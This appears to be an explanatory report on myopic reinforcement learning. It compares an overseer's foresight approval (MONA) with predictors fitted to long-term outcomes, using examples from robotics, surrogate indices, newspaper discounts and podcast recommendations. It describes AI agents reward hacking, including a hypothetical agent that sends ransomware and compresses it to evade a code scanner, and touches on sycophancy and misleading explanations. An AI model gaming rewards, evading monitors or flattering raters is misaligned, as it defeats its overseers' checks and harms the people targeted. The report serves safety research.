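# Overseer forecasts versus outcome-trained predictors as rewards for short-sighted AI training

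## Short-sighted training and the need for foresight in the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring its actions. Actions that score well become more likely, and the others become less likely. The method first became known for its use in games such as Go. Developers now also use it to improve language models at mathematics, writing software and long tasks that involve tools.

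The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and an agent under heavy training can find ways to get a high reward that nobody wanted. In some of these, the agent sets something up early, for no immediate reward, and gets more reward later. One proposed remedy is to train the agent short-sightedly, so that training strengthens each action only for its immediate reward. This removes the incentive to set up exploits, but also the incentive for legitimate preparation, so the designers have to build a judgement about the future into the reward itself. This judgement can come from an overseer, who says in advance whether an action looks useful, or from a predictor trained on records of how earlier actions turned out.

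### Steps, rewards and the discount factor

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the standard terms of reinforcement learning in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a number called the reward. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an ending, such as one game of chess.

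One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for people to bring some, or (when the charge is low) return to its base to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

When a language model acts as an agent, a step is usually one turn. The model writes a response, which may include a tool call, and the tool's output becomes part of the next state. Such episodes last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models. Often the only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the task succeeded.

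Ordinary RL trains the agent to choose its action at step *t* so as to maximize the expected sum of this reward and all later ones up to the final step *T*. Myopic optimization keeps only the first term:

$$\text{Ordinary RL:}\quad \max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T \,\right]$$

$$\text{Myopic optimization:}\quad \max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t \,\right]$$

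The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. At γ = 0, every term after the first vanishes and the upper line reduces to the lower one. The optimization horizon is the number of steps of reward that count towards an action. It is one step for myopic optimization and the rest of the episode for ordinary RL, and a designer can also choose a horizon in between.

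A reward at the end of an episode can strengthen an action at the beginning because each action is credited with the discounted sum of rewards from its step onwards. The sum from step *t* equals the reward at step *t* plus γ times the sum from step *t* + 1, so an algorithm can work backwards. Take an episode of three actions with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and let γ be 0.9. The last action has a total of 1, the middle one has 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the first has 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The first two actions get credit for what they led to, even though they received no reward themselves. Many algorithms pass credit back using a table or a neural network that estimates the value of each state, and they repeatedly revise each state's estimate based on the estimates for the states that follow it. If γ is zero, the same episode gives totals of 0, 0 and 1, and the first two actions get no credit.

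Some algorithms now common for language models achieve the same thing more crudely. As Zhang explains, they give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an episode the same credit, based on how the whole episode turned out. A wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions after it. This is imprecise, but it's still ordinary RL in the sense that matters here, because what happens at turn 60 affects how training treats turn 3.

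### Measured and intended outcomes

In April 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a bounty of a few cents for every rat's tail people brought to a police station. The historian Michael Vann, who found the records, told the story to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The files list a few hundred dead rats a day at first, then commonly 7,000 to 14,000, and more than 20,000 on the peak day. After about three months officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails for the bounty and letting the animals go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from across the surrounding region of Tonkin.

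The measured outcome was the number of tails, while the intended outcome was fewer rats and, through that, less plague. The two presumably went together quite well when the scheme began, since the easiest way to get a tail was to kill a rat, but they stopped doing so because the authorities paid for tails.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formally define this pattern. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a "base policy", some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes the proxy and gets less true reward than the base policy did. One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is a short total commute, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with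 shorter commutes under typical human driving. Once training optimizes average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes become worse than under the base policy.

This definition has the advantage of not requiring the proxy to be bad. A measure can be sensible for the behaviour its designers had in mind and fail only on behaviour that appears under optimization. So a forecast can be accurate and still mislead. Someone could have predicted exactly how many rat tails each household would deliver next month and still have known very little about how many rats would be left in the sewers.

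Some tasks don't have this gap. In Go, designers want the program to win, and a win is exactly what the program records. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. The move's success was good news whether or not anyone understood it. For open-ended work such as dialogue or operating a computer, designers cannot specify what they want nearly as precisely. A baffling strategy with a high score may then be a discovery, or it may have reached a situation in which the score is meaningless.

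### Single-step and multi-step reward hacks

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In a single-step reward hack, the agent takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it. In a multi-step reward hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy with a high total reward, and reaching that total requires at least two of the steps, none of which is enough alone.

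The Hanoi case includes an example of each. A man who catches a rat, cuts off its tail and releases it commits a single-step hack, because the single act of handing in a live rat's tail earns him the money. Rat farming is a multi-step hack. Breeding and raising rats earns nothing by itself, and cutting tails without breeding earns money only for the rats the farmer can catch, so he needs both steps to get the farm's income. A familiar single-step hack among language models is sycophancy, where the model tells a user what the user would like to hear and gets a good rating for it.

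This classification depends heavily on where a step ends. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way that the agent could take into account in its next action, so a long document that a model writes without interruption is one step. If the Hanoi police had paid once a year, under a fixed plan that each rat-catcher filed in January, the whole rat farm would have counted as a single step. Designers can choose the step size, so they partly choose which exploits count as multi-step.

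In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rely on two assumptions to treat single-step and multi-step reward hacking differently. The first is that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long course of action. They point out that a single action offers fewer openings for tampering with a sensor or undermining a later evaluation, and that a long plan can lead into states no human has ever met, where nobody knows what to look for. The second is that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. They note that a designer can keep steps small enough to limit the damage each one can do, and that rewards for distant outcomes favour general-purpose means to an end, which they regard as an especially dangerous form of reward hacking. Both assumptions look reasonable for small steps but weaken as steps grow, and the paper acknowledges that very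 long or very consequential single steps are hard to evaluate too.

Myopic optimization is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. If training credits each action only with its own reward, and keeping a breeding pair of rats has a reward of zero, then training gives the agent no reason to keep one, however many tails would follow. This holds even if the people in charge have never thought of rat farming and would not recognize it. But short-sighted training does not discourage an agent from cutting the tail off a live rat and handing it in, because that is rewarded at once.

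### What a short-sighted agent lacks

The same reasoning applies to everything useful that takes preparation. Suppose that the can-collecting robot finds 2 cans per step on average when it searches and half a can when it waits. Suppose too that each search has an even chance of taking a high battery down to low, and an even chance of running a low one flat. With a low battery the robot then faces these immediate rewards:

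| Action with a low battery | Expected immediate reward |
|---|---|
| Search | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 |
| Wait | 0.5 |
| Recharge | 0 |

A myopic robot waits. Waiting uses no charge, so the robot faces the same choice at every later step and keeps waiting, collecting half a can per step. If it recharged, it could search twice on average before the battery was low again, collecting 4 cans in three steps, or 1.33 per step. Ordinary RL learns to recharge for any discount factor above about 0.29. With a discount factor of zero, no amount of training will produce this policy, because recharging never earns an immediate reward.

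Adding a bonus of more than 0.5 for recharging when the battery is low fixes the myopic robot's behaviour. It recharges, then searches, then recharges again, exactly as the far-sighted robot does. The myopic robot still gives no weight to the future. Whoever set the bonus considered the future consequences and built them into the immediate reward, which is the only reward a myopic agent responds to.

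Farquhar and colleagues name the two mechanisms. In "foresight-via-optimization", the training procedure passes later rewards back to earlier actions. In "foresight-via-reward", the person or system that sets the reward considers what an action will be good for and raises the reward to match. Reinforcement learning gets most of its power from the first mechanism, which is also how the agent finds strategies, good or bad, that no human had foreseen. The second limits the agent's training incentives to strategies whose usefulness the person or system setting the reward could already see.

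Sutton and Barto's textbook states an old objection to foresight in the reward. They advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, not for subgoals such as capturing pieces, because the program might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In their view, the reward should convey what the designer wants and leave the agent to find out how to achieve it. This is good advice for chess, where the measured outcome is the intended one. It is much weaker where the two differ, because an agent that is free to choose its own methods may well learn to exploit the faulty measure. The objection still partly applies even then, since a forecast that overrates captured pieces will produce an agent that captures too many.

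Unlike the robot, a language model does not start from nothing. A model trained only to predict the next word can still write a coherent paragraph, because it has learned the patterns that human planning leaves in text. Some planning may therefore survive short-sighted training without any forecast in the reward, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a plain myopic agent will sometimes be good enough. But training on immediate rewards alone would not improve the planning a model absorbed from text, and would tend to weaken it where preparation lowers the immediate reward. For long tasks that the model cannot already do, the forecast has to come from something other than pretraining.

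The foresight in the reward could come from the overseer. This idea goes back at least to Paul Christiano's proposal, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, for an agent that always takes the action it expects a human would rate most highly after considering it at length. MONA bases its reward on a judgement of this kind, which the overseer makes without seeing the action's results. The foresight could instead come from a predictor trained on recorded long-term outcomes. Older work on delayed rewards includes similar methods. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on scoring the individual turns of long tasks, describes one family that moves a delayed reward to the decisions that make the final outcome predictable.

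Either forecast would get the robot to its charger, but if it can also reward the first step of an exploit that succeeds later, the short horizon no longer protects against that exploit. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind paper, starts from the worry that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, until the method amounts to ordinary RL. If the Hanoi police had paid rat-catchers each day for work that promised results, an inspector who found a cage of breeding rats would have had to be persuaded to pay for it. A clerk who set each day's pay from the ledgers might have noticed only that households with such cages later delivered many tails, and so paid for the cages.

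## How an overseer's forecast becomes the reward

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano made his proposal in a December 2014 essay, which Arbital reproduces. He calls the human overseer Hugh and the AI agent Arthur. Hugh rarely rates anything himself, because Arthur works from predictions of what Hugh would say. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can think for much longer than a real person would have time to, with computers and assistants to help him.

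Christiano wants Hugh to rate one action above another if Hugh expects it to have better consequences. When that forecast serves as a reward, it also has to express how much is at stake, as Christiano shows with an example. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses, however terrible a collapse would be. Christiano recommends that Hugh judge the action by what Arthur could have known, and that he penalize a wrong crossing far more than needless caution.

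Christiano's main claim for this design is that it fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and people notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. Christiano also argues that Hugh can approve improvements to Arthur, including a better overseer, so early design mistakes need not become permanent. But an apathetic Hugh is a rather favourable case. Christiano notes that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that maximizes his approval might find those actions.

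Christiano concedes that Arthur is not an optimal agent. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of his decisions. A chess program, for example, should play good moves, some of which will not look good to Hugh. Christiano's partial answer is that Hugh can rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play Arthur explores, and think about each one in depth. He leaves open whether a useful agent would need an extremely powerful overseer, and whether an agent might develop its own goals while predicting Hugh. He also acknowledges that there is much more data on what leads to what than on what a user approves of. This shortage of approval data is one reason recorded outcomes are an attractive alternative source of foresight.

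### The two parts of the reward

Arthur consults a predicted rating every time he acts. In MONA, the overseer's ratings serve as rewards during training, and the trained agent then acts without them. The immediate reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is a sum:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t, a_t) = r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the reward the environment gives for that step, and $r^A$ is the foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's future prospects. Training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest $r^I + r^A$ in each state.

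The can-collecting robot waits when its battery is low, although a routine of searching and recharging would bring in 1.33 cans per step. An overseer who knows that routine can calculate how much more a full battery is worth than a low one. A robot with a low battery needs one step to recharge, and a step is worth 1.33 cans, so the difference is 1.33 cans. The overseer gives searching on a low battery half of this as approval, because the search has an even chance of ending in a rescue, which leaves the robot fully charged.

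| Action with a low battery | Environment's reward | Approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Recharge | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The robot now recharges. The overseer's figures need not be exact, but they must be on the same scale as the environment's rewards. If the overseer scored actions out of 1 and gave recharging 0.4, the robot would wait instead. Farquhar and colleagues add that the two parts are often hard to separate in practice. A designer can use a single score that covers both, as they did in their experiments with language models.

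An agent trained this way can do better than the person whose plans the overseer has in mind. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where approval equals the total reward an expert would collect from the next state onward. The agent can then compare every available first action, each followed by the expert's play, so it collects at least as much reward as the expert. This partly answers Christiano's worry about the limits of Hugh's ability, because the overseer only has to judge the state an action leads to, not think of the action. But the proof covers only measured reward, and it assumes the overseer knows how well the expert would do from every state.

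### What the overseer may look at

The overseer scores an action on the basis of the state in which the agent took it and the action itself. The state can include everything that happened earlier in the episode. Farquhar and colleagues do not allow approval to depend on direct observation of what the action led to. The reason is visible in the algebra. Suppose the overseer waited until the end of the episode and set the approval for each action to the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. The immediate reward would then be

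$$r^I_t + r^A_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

which is exactly what ordinary RL maximizes. Training would still handle one step at a time, but every later reward would come back in through the approval, including the income from a rat farm.

The rule excludes several published methods that score the steps of a solution automatically, for instance by completing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the final answer is right. It is also stricter than Christiano's essay, in which Hugh could use hindsight. An overseer may still draw on general experience. For example, a police inspector in Hanoi who knew that traps catch rats could have approved of somebody setting one without waiting to count the tails from that trap.

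In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Rohin Shah, a MONA co-author, recommended a small relaxation for agents that operate a computer. The overseer would also see the literal next state, such as the page that loads after a click. In his example, an agent that has to book a restaurant table clicks on the menu link. An inattentive overseer might approve that click, though the same overseer should then approve of going back and clicking the booking link. Seeing the loaded page would help the overseer avoid such mistakes.

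The next state is, strictly speaking, an observed consequence, but showing it to the overseer still seems fairly safe. None of the agent's later actions can have affected it, so a payoff that needs a further step cannot have arrived yet. Showing the next state is a bigger relaxation when the steps are larger. Shah also advised against steps as small as a single click and suggested allowing perhaps 100 such actions in each, in which case the next state shows the overseer what 100 clicks achieved.

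### Who can be the overseer

Within that rule, designers can choose from many kinds of overseer. Farquhar and colleagues list a hand-written formula, a person who gives scores or preferences, a reward model (a network trained to predict such human judgements) and a language model that checks steps against written principles. The overseer can also be slow, because designers can collect the approvals offline. They could commission a research project to assess an action, or open a prediction market, although a market has its own problems.

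The overseers in the paper's experiments were much simpler. In one experiment, a language model writes ten tests for a short program and then writes the program. A fixed copy of the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scores each test. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected answer is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. In another experiment, the model summarizes a loan application and then decides on the loan from its summary alone. A fixed copy rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the summary alludes to the applicant's nationality, and the model loses 0.1 points for each point of that rating. Neither rater had to forecast anything. The researchers supplied most of the foresight when they decided in advance to check for correct tests and neutral summaries.

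Their third experiment uses a grid world where the agent should push exactly one box into a hole. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that did this correctly, and added random noise to imitate a fallible overseer. Designers of real systems will seldom have a correct policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports a test in the same grid world with approval from a trained model. The best such overseer led to no observed reward hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These were pilot runs with reduced training, and the shortfall looks more like too little optimization than another form of hacking.

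The agent may also explain its action before the overseer scores it. More plans can then earn approval, since the agent might find a strategy that no human would have thought of and show why it should work. The score still depends on how good the action looks in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think that such explanations do not undermine the case for MONA, but they warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An overseer who cannot check an explanation will reward a false one if it is convincing.

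### From recorded episodes to training updates

MONA needs no new learning algorithm. Most of the experiments use a policy-gradient method, one of a standard family of algorithms that adjust a neural network so that actions with more credit become more probable. Farquhar and colleagues change only the data that the algorithm receives:

1. The agent plays full episodes, and the system records every state, action and reward.
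2. The training code cuts each recording into episodes of a single step.
3. It adds the overseer's approval to the reward for each step, unless the reward already includes it.
4. It runs the usual policy-gradient update on these one-step episodes.

Since each episode now ends after one action, the algorithm has no later reward to pass back. In the earlier episode with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, ordinary RL credited the three actions with 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the overseer's approvals are 0.5, −0.2 and 0, MONA credits them with 0.5, −0.2 and 1. The middle action then tends to become less likely, even though it may have contributed to the episode's success.

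The cut affects only learning. The agent still plays whole episodes during training and reaches late situations through its own early actions, so it practices at turn 60 as well as at turn 3.

### Looking M steps ahead

A designer can also settle for something between MONA and ordinary RL. In the M-step variant, training credits an action with the environment's rewards for M steps, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that:

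$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r^I_t + \gamma\, r^I_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M-1} r^I_{t+M-1} + r^A_{t+M-1} \,\right]$$

At M = 1 this is MONA. If M covers the rest of the episode, nothing remains for the overseer to forecast and the method becomes ordinary RL. (The formula that Farquhar and colleagues print runs one step further, but their experiments count M as it is here.)

The optimization horizon M sets how much of the agent's foresight comes from optimization and how much from the overseer. A larger M usually produces a more capable agent because training can pick up useful consequences that nobody foresaw, but this also lets training find more multi-step exploits. A discount factor also makes an agent more short-sighted, but it reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value. With M = 5 and no discounting,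 the next few rewards count in full and the one 20 steps away is excluded.

When M is larger than 1, rewards beyond the M-step horizon can still indirectly influence what the agent learns. With M = 2, training credits the action at step 1 with the environment's rewards at steps 1 and 2. The reward at step 2 depends on the agent's action there, which is trained partly on the reward at step 3. The reward at step 3 can therefore affect what the agent learns to do at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues call these effects hard to predict, but think they are probably more benign than those of directly optimizing for the distant reward. A longer horizon can also lower the total reward. In a small example they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes one worth −91.

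M generally has to be shorter than an exploit to keep it out of reach. Designers won't know the exploit's length in advance, so the paper advises conservative estimates for both M and the step size.

### Why the overseer need not detect the exploit

Developers currently deal with most reward hacking by changing the reward so that it no longer reinforces a bad behaviour, which works only if somebody notices the behaviour. Under MONA, an action that is useful only because of consequences the overseer does not foresee earns no extra reward for that usefulness. This holds even if the overseer does not recognize the plan as an exploit, as long as the overseer has no reason to approve of its early steps.

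Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes money by operating a computer and discovers that it can do so by sending phishing emails with ransomware. The developers did not expect this, but they scan all outgoing code, and the scanner catches the ransomware. If they train against the scanner with ordinary RL, a capable agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, because episodes with compression end in more money and fewer alarms. Under MONA, compression would have to be rewarded at the step in which it happens. An overseer who has never thought about evading scanners would see compressed code as no more useful than uncompressed code, so training does not favour it.

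The example works cleanly only if the compression and the alarm happen in different steps. If the agent compresses and sends the code in one step, and an alarm lowers the reward for that same step, the agent benefits from compression immediately. Even then, it would do just as well by sending nothing, unless the overseer or the environment also rewards sending the code.

The overseer must also have no mistaken reason to approve. An overseer who likes small files because they are tidy would reward compression, and the agent would arrive at the exploit by accident. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that each step towards a disastrous exploit might look best to the humans judging it. They regard such accidents as far less dangerous than exploits found through optimization, which is plausible, since few harmful plans look best at every step. They also find, in a formal analysis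 in the paper, that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards.

Training doesn't encourage an action that earns no extra reward, but it doesn't penalise it either. If a model already tended to compress its code before training, an indifferent overseer would do little to stop it, though needless steps usually have some drawback that lowers their reward. Good plans also go unrewarded when the overseer can't see their value. A move as baffling as AlphaGo's 37th would get no credit for the advantage it brought later.

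### Comparison with RLHF

MONA closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People score or compare individual replies, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If one reply counts as one step, this is already myopic optimization of an overseer's approval. The rater typically judges the reply without seeing what the user does with it, and later turns of the conversation don't affect the reply's reward. The MONA paper accepts this comparison and argues that RLHF on single replies already avoids multi-step reward hacking and is preferable, from a safety perspective, to training on whole episodes.

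Raters also seem to supply some foresight without being asked. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that human feedback often contains foresight and can be modelled as a judgement of how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do. For example, a rater who gives a half-finished proof a good mark is probably judging how the finished proof will turn out.

Process supervision, in which people or models score the individual steps of a solution, does not by itself give the same protection as MONA, because developers can combine it with ordinary RL. Each step then also gets credit for the scores of later steps, so an agent can gain by accepting a poor score now to set up better ones. Shah therefore treats the kind of feedback and whether rewards flow back to earlier steps as largely separate choices. In the main experiments, he and his colleagues gave MONA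 and ordinary RL identical feedback and changed only whether rewards flowed back.

MONA differs from single-reply RLHF mainly in what it can add for long tasks. Its overseer has to judge what a tool call at turn 3 will be worth at turn 60, which is much harder than judging whether a reply reads well. Its reward can also include signals from the environment, such as whether a program runs, and designers can have training count rewards from the next few steps and rely on the overseer's judgement for anything later. It offers no improvement on sycophancy and other single-step hacks.

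## How a predictor fitted to real outcomes becomes the reward

A company can fit a statistical model to its records of how earlier episodes ended and use the model's forecast as the immediate reward, in place of an overseer's forecast.

### From records to a score

Developers build such a reward in four stages:

1. They run an existing system and record the state, the action and the early signals for each decision. Early signals are whatever shows up soon after the action, such as a click or a purchase.
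2. They wait for the long-term outcome, for example whether each customer still subscribes after 18 months.
3. They fit a model that predicts this outcome from the earlier data.
4. They score new actions with the model's forecast, without waiting another 18 months.

Let $Y$ be the long-term outcome and $\pi_0$ the logging policy, which is the way the existing system chose its actions. The reward is then

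$$r_P(s_t, a_t) = \hat{f}(s_t, a_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\, Y \mid s_t, a_t \,\right]$$

This is the expected outcome if the system takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then follows the logging policy. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) defines the value of a podcast recommendation at Spotify this way, with $Y$ as the total of the user's later rewards.

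Many ordinary RL algorithms estimate the same kind of quantity, but they keep re-estimating it as the agent changes. In this report, an outcome-trained predictor stays fixed while the agent trains. If developers kept refitting it to the agent's latest episodes, a newly discovered payoff would soon raise the scores of the steps that led to it, and the method would become more like ordinary RL.

The can-collecting robot shows how much the logging policy matters. Suppose the outcome is the total reward over 100 steps, and developers have records from two older robots that occasionally took a random action. One robot searched while its battery was high and waited once it was low. The other always waited. If the rare random actions are otherwise ignored, accurate models of the two sets of records would give these forecasts:

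| Action with a low battery | Records of the robot that searched | Records of the robot that always waited |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 50.5 | 49 |
| Wait | 50 | 50 |
| Recharge | 52.5 | 49.5 |

All six forecasts are correct. A new robot trained on the first column recharges, because the older robot went on to use its full battery, but one trained on the second column waits, because the older robot did nothing with a full battery. An overseer who knew the routine of searching and recharging could have rewarded recharging without any record of it.

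As Maystre and his co-authors note, an agent that always takes the action with the highest forecast does at least as well from every state as the logging policy on the measured outcome. Farquhar and colleagues' proof that a MONA agent can match or beat an expert uses the same reasoning, with the expert in place of the logging policy. The forecasts have to be accurate, so the records must contain every relevant action in every relevant kind of state.

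The records must also show what the actions caused. Suppose a newspaper's staff have mostly given discounts to subscribers who phoned to cancel. Subscribers with discounts will then have left more often than the rest. A model fitted to these records may give discounts a low score even if the discounts persuaded many people to stay. Developers can avoid this by choosing some of the logged actions at random, so that subscribers with and without discounts are otherwise alike.

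### Reading the action or its early effects

The predictor in the formula takes only the state and the action as input, so it can score an action as soon as the agent takes it. If the predictor is fixed, it seems to satisfy MONA's rule, as worded, against observing what an action led to, since the old records are a kind of general experience. It may still reward the first step of an exploit if the records contain completed exploits. The records also give it little basis for scoring an action unlike any they contain.

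Other predictors read the early signals, $x_t$, instead of the action:

$$\hat{g}(s_t, x_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\, Y \mid s_t, x_t \,\right]$$

Such a predictor can score an action that nobody has tried, because its only input is the action's first effects. The score is useful only if those effects predict the same outcomes whatever caused them.

How early a signal is depends on how often the agent acts. If the signal arrives before the agent's next action, using it is much like showing MONA's overseer the page that loads after a click. But if the signals cover a month in which the agent acts a thousand times, its later actions can change the signals and therefore the rewards for its earlier actions. Myopic optimization was supposed to rule this out.

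Developers can also combine the two kinds of predictor. They fit a signal-reading predictor to old records, use its forecasts in place of the missing outcomes in a recent experiment, and then fit an action-reading model to the filled-in data.

### The surrogate index

Economists and medical researchers often need to estimate a treatment's long-term effect before they can observe it. Cancer researchers, for instance, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed combining many early signals into one forecast of the long-term outcome. They fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signals, using data on people for whom both are known. Then they apply the model to people in an experiment too recent to have final outcomes. The average forecast for the treated group minus the average for the control group estimates the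 treatment's long-term effect.

The key assumption is surrogacy. It requires that, once the early signals and a person's background are known, whether the person received the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

$W$ is the treatment, $Y$ the outcome, $S$ the early signals and $X$ the background. Surrogacy fails if the treatment also affects the outcome through something the signals do not measure. For example, smaller school classes might raise later earnings through social skills that test scores do not capture. The method also needs comparability, meaning that the same signals and background predict the same outcomes in both sets of people. The experiment must also assign the treatment at random, or at least in a way that the recorded background accounts for.

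In the revised version of their paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) test the method on GAIN, a 1980s California program that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. The program raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and her co-authors set the long-term Riverside outcomes aside and fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They then estimated the program's effect in Riverside from the first few quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments.

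| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect according to the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so extrapolating from the first six quarters would have overestimated it by almost half its early size. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the actual long-term effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. However, researchers without the nine-year data would not have known that six quarters were enough and three were too few, so Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched real long-term results.

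They also used the data they had set aside to check the assumptions. With six quarters of signals, the treatment added only 0.4 points to the employment that the signals already explained, which is consistent with surrogacy. Comparability failed, because long-term employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among people with the same signals elsewhere. The estimate may have remained good because an error shared by everybody cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Likewise, a reward that is too high by the same amount for every action does no harm. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data could only narrow the effect on employment to between −18.6 and 12.4 points.

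Unlike anyone in GAIN, an agent trained on an index tries to raise it, and may find actions that change the signals without changing the outcome. Athey and her co-authors give the example of an index based on clicks and fitted to informative advertisements, where people who click are often interested in buying. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without that interest. They suggest adding further signals, such as time spent on the seller's website. This makes the index harder to raise without changing the outcome, though an agent under enough training pressure could learn to raise the added signals too.

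In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report a similar example from a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. A platform might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer indicate activity on day 60 as it did before.

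The forecast can have the wrong sign even without any gaming. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a 2024 paper on repairing surrogate indices, describes a change that greatly increases use among subscribers who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduces it among those close to leaving. The change raises average use but reduces the number of subscribers.

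### Discounts at a newspaper

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. A discount loses money on subscribers who would have paid full price, but makes money on those it keeps for years. The newspaper wanted to maximize revenue over three years, but could not wait that long before each campaign.

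In August 2018 the researchers gave 806 of about 45,000 subscribers a discount for eight weeks, lowering their price from $6.93 a week to $4.99. They chose these subscribers at random, giving those who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance of selection. The early signals were the revenue from each subscriber over the next six months and the subscriber's reading in 20 sections of the website during that time. A model fitted to older records used these signals to forecast three-year revenue. The researchers then used the forecasts to learn which kinds of subscribers should get the discount.

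The resulting policy would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers. Its estimated gain over giving nobody a discount was 40 dollars per subscriber over three years (95% confidence interval 10 to 75 dollars). A second experiment in July 2019 covered about 95,000 subscribers and tested six offers: four discounts, a gift card and a plain thank-you email. The best policy according to the index sent the email to about a quarter of subscribers, gave one of the two smallest discounts to about half, and sent nothing to most of the rest. Yang and his co-authors estimated the total gain from both experiments at 4 to 5 million dollars over three years.

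Those totals are largely forecasts. A check against 18 months of actual revenue after the first experiment provides stronger evidence. A policy learned from the six-month index earned 8 dollars less per subscriber than one learned from the actual 18-month revenue, with a confidence interval from −24 to 5 dollars, so the data could not distinguish the two. Policies that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts. An index based on the first month alone also failed, as one might expect, since the discount lasted eight weeks.

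The target here was long-term, and Yang and colleagues report no exploit. The policy had little opportunity to find one, because it made one decision per subscriber in each experiment and chose from a short list of offers that people had written. This made a multi-step reward hack impossible. The experiments show that a forecast can replace a slow outcome when a policy chooses among ordinary actions, but they provide little evidence about whether this works for an agent that can invent its own.

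### Podcasts and pins

Spotify's recommender makes many more decisions and chooses from a much larger set of actions. The older system recommended the podcast a user was most likely to play immediately. Maystre, Russo and Zhao observed that people often don't keep listening to the shows they are most likely to try. Their score multiplies two forecasts: how much the recommendation raises the chance that the user plays the show today, and how many more days of listening will follow if the user does.

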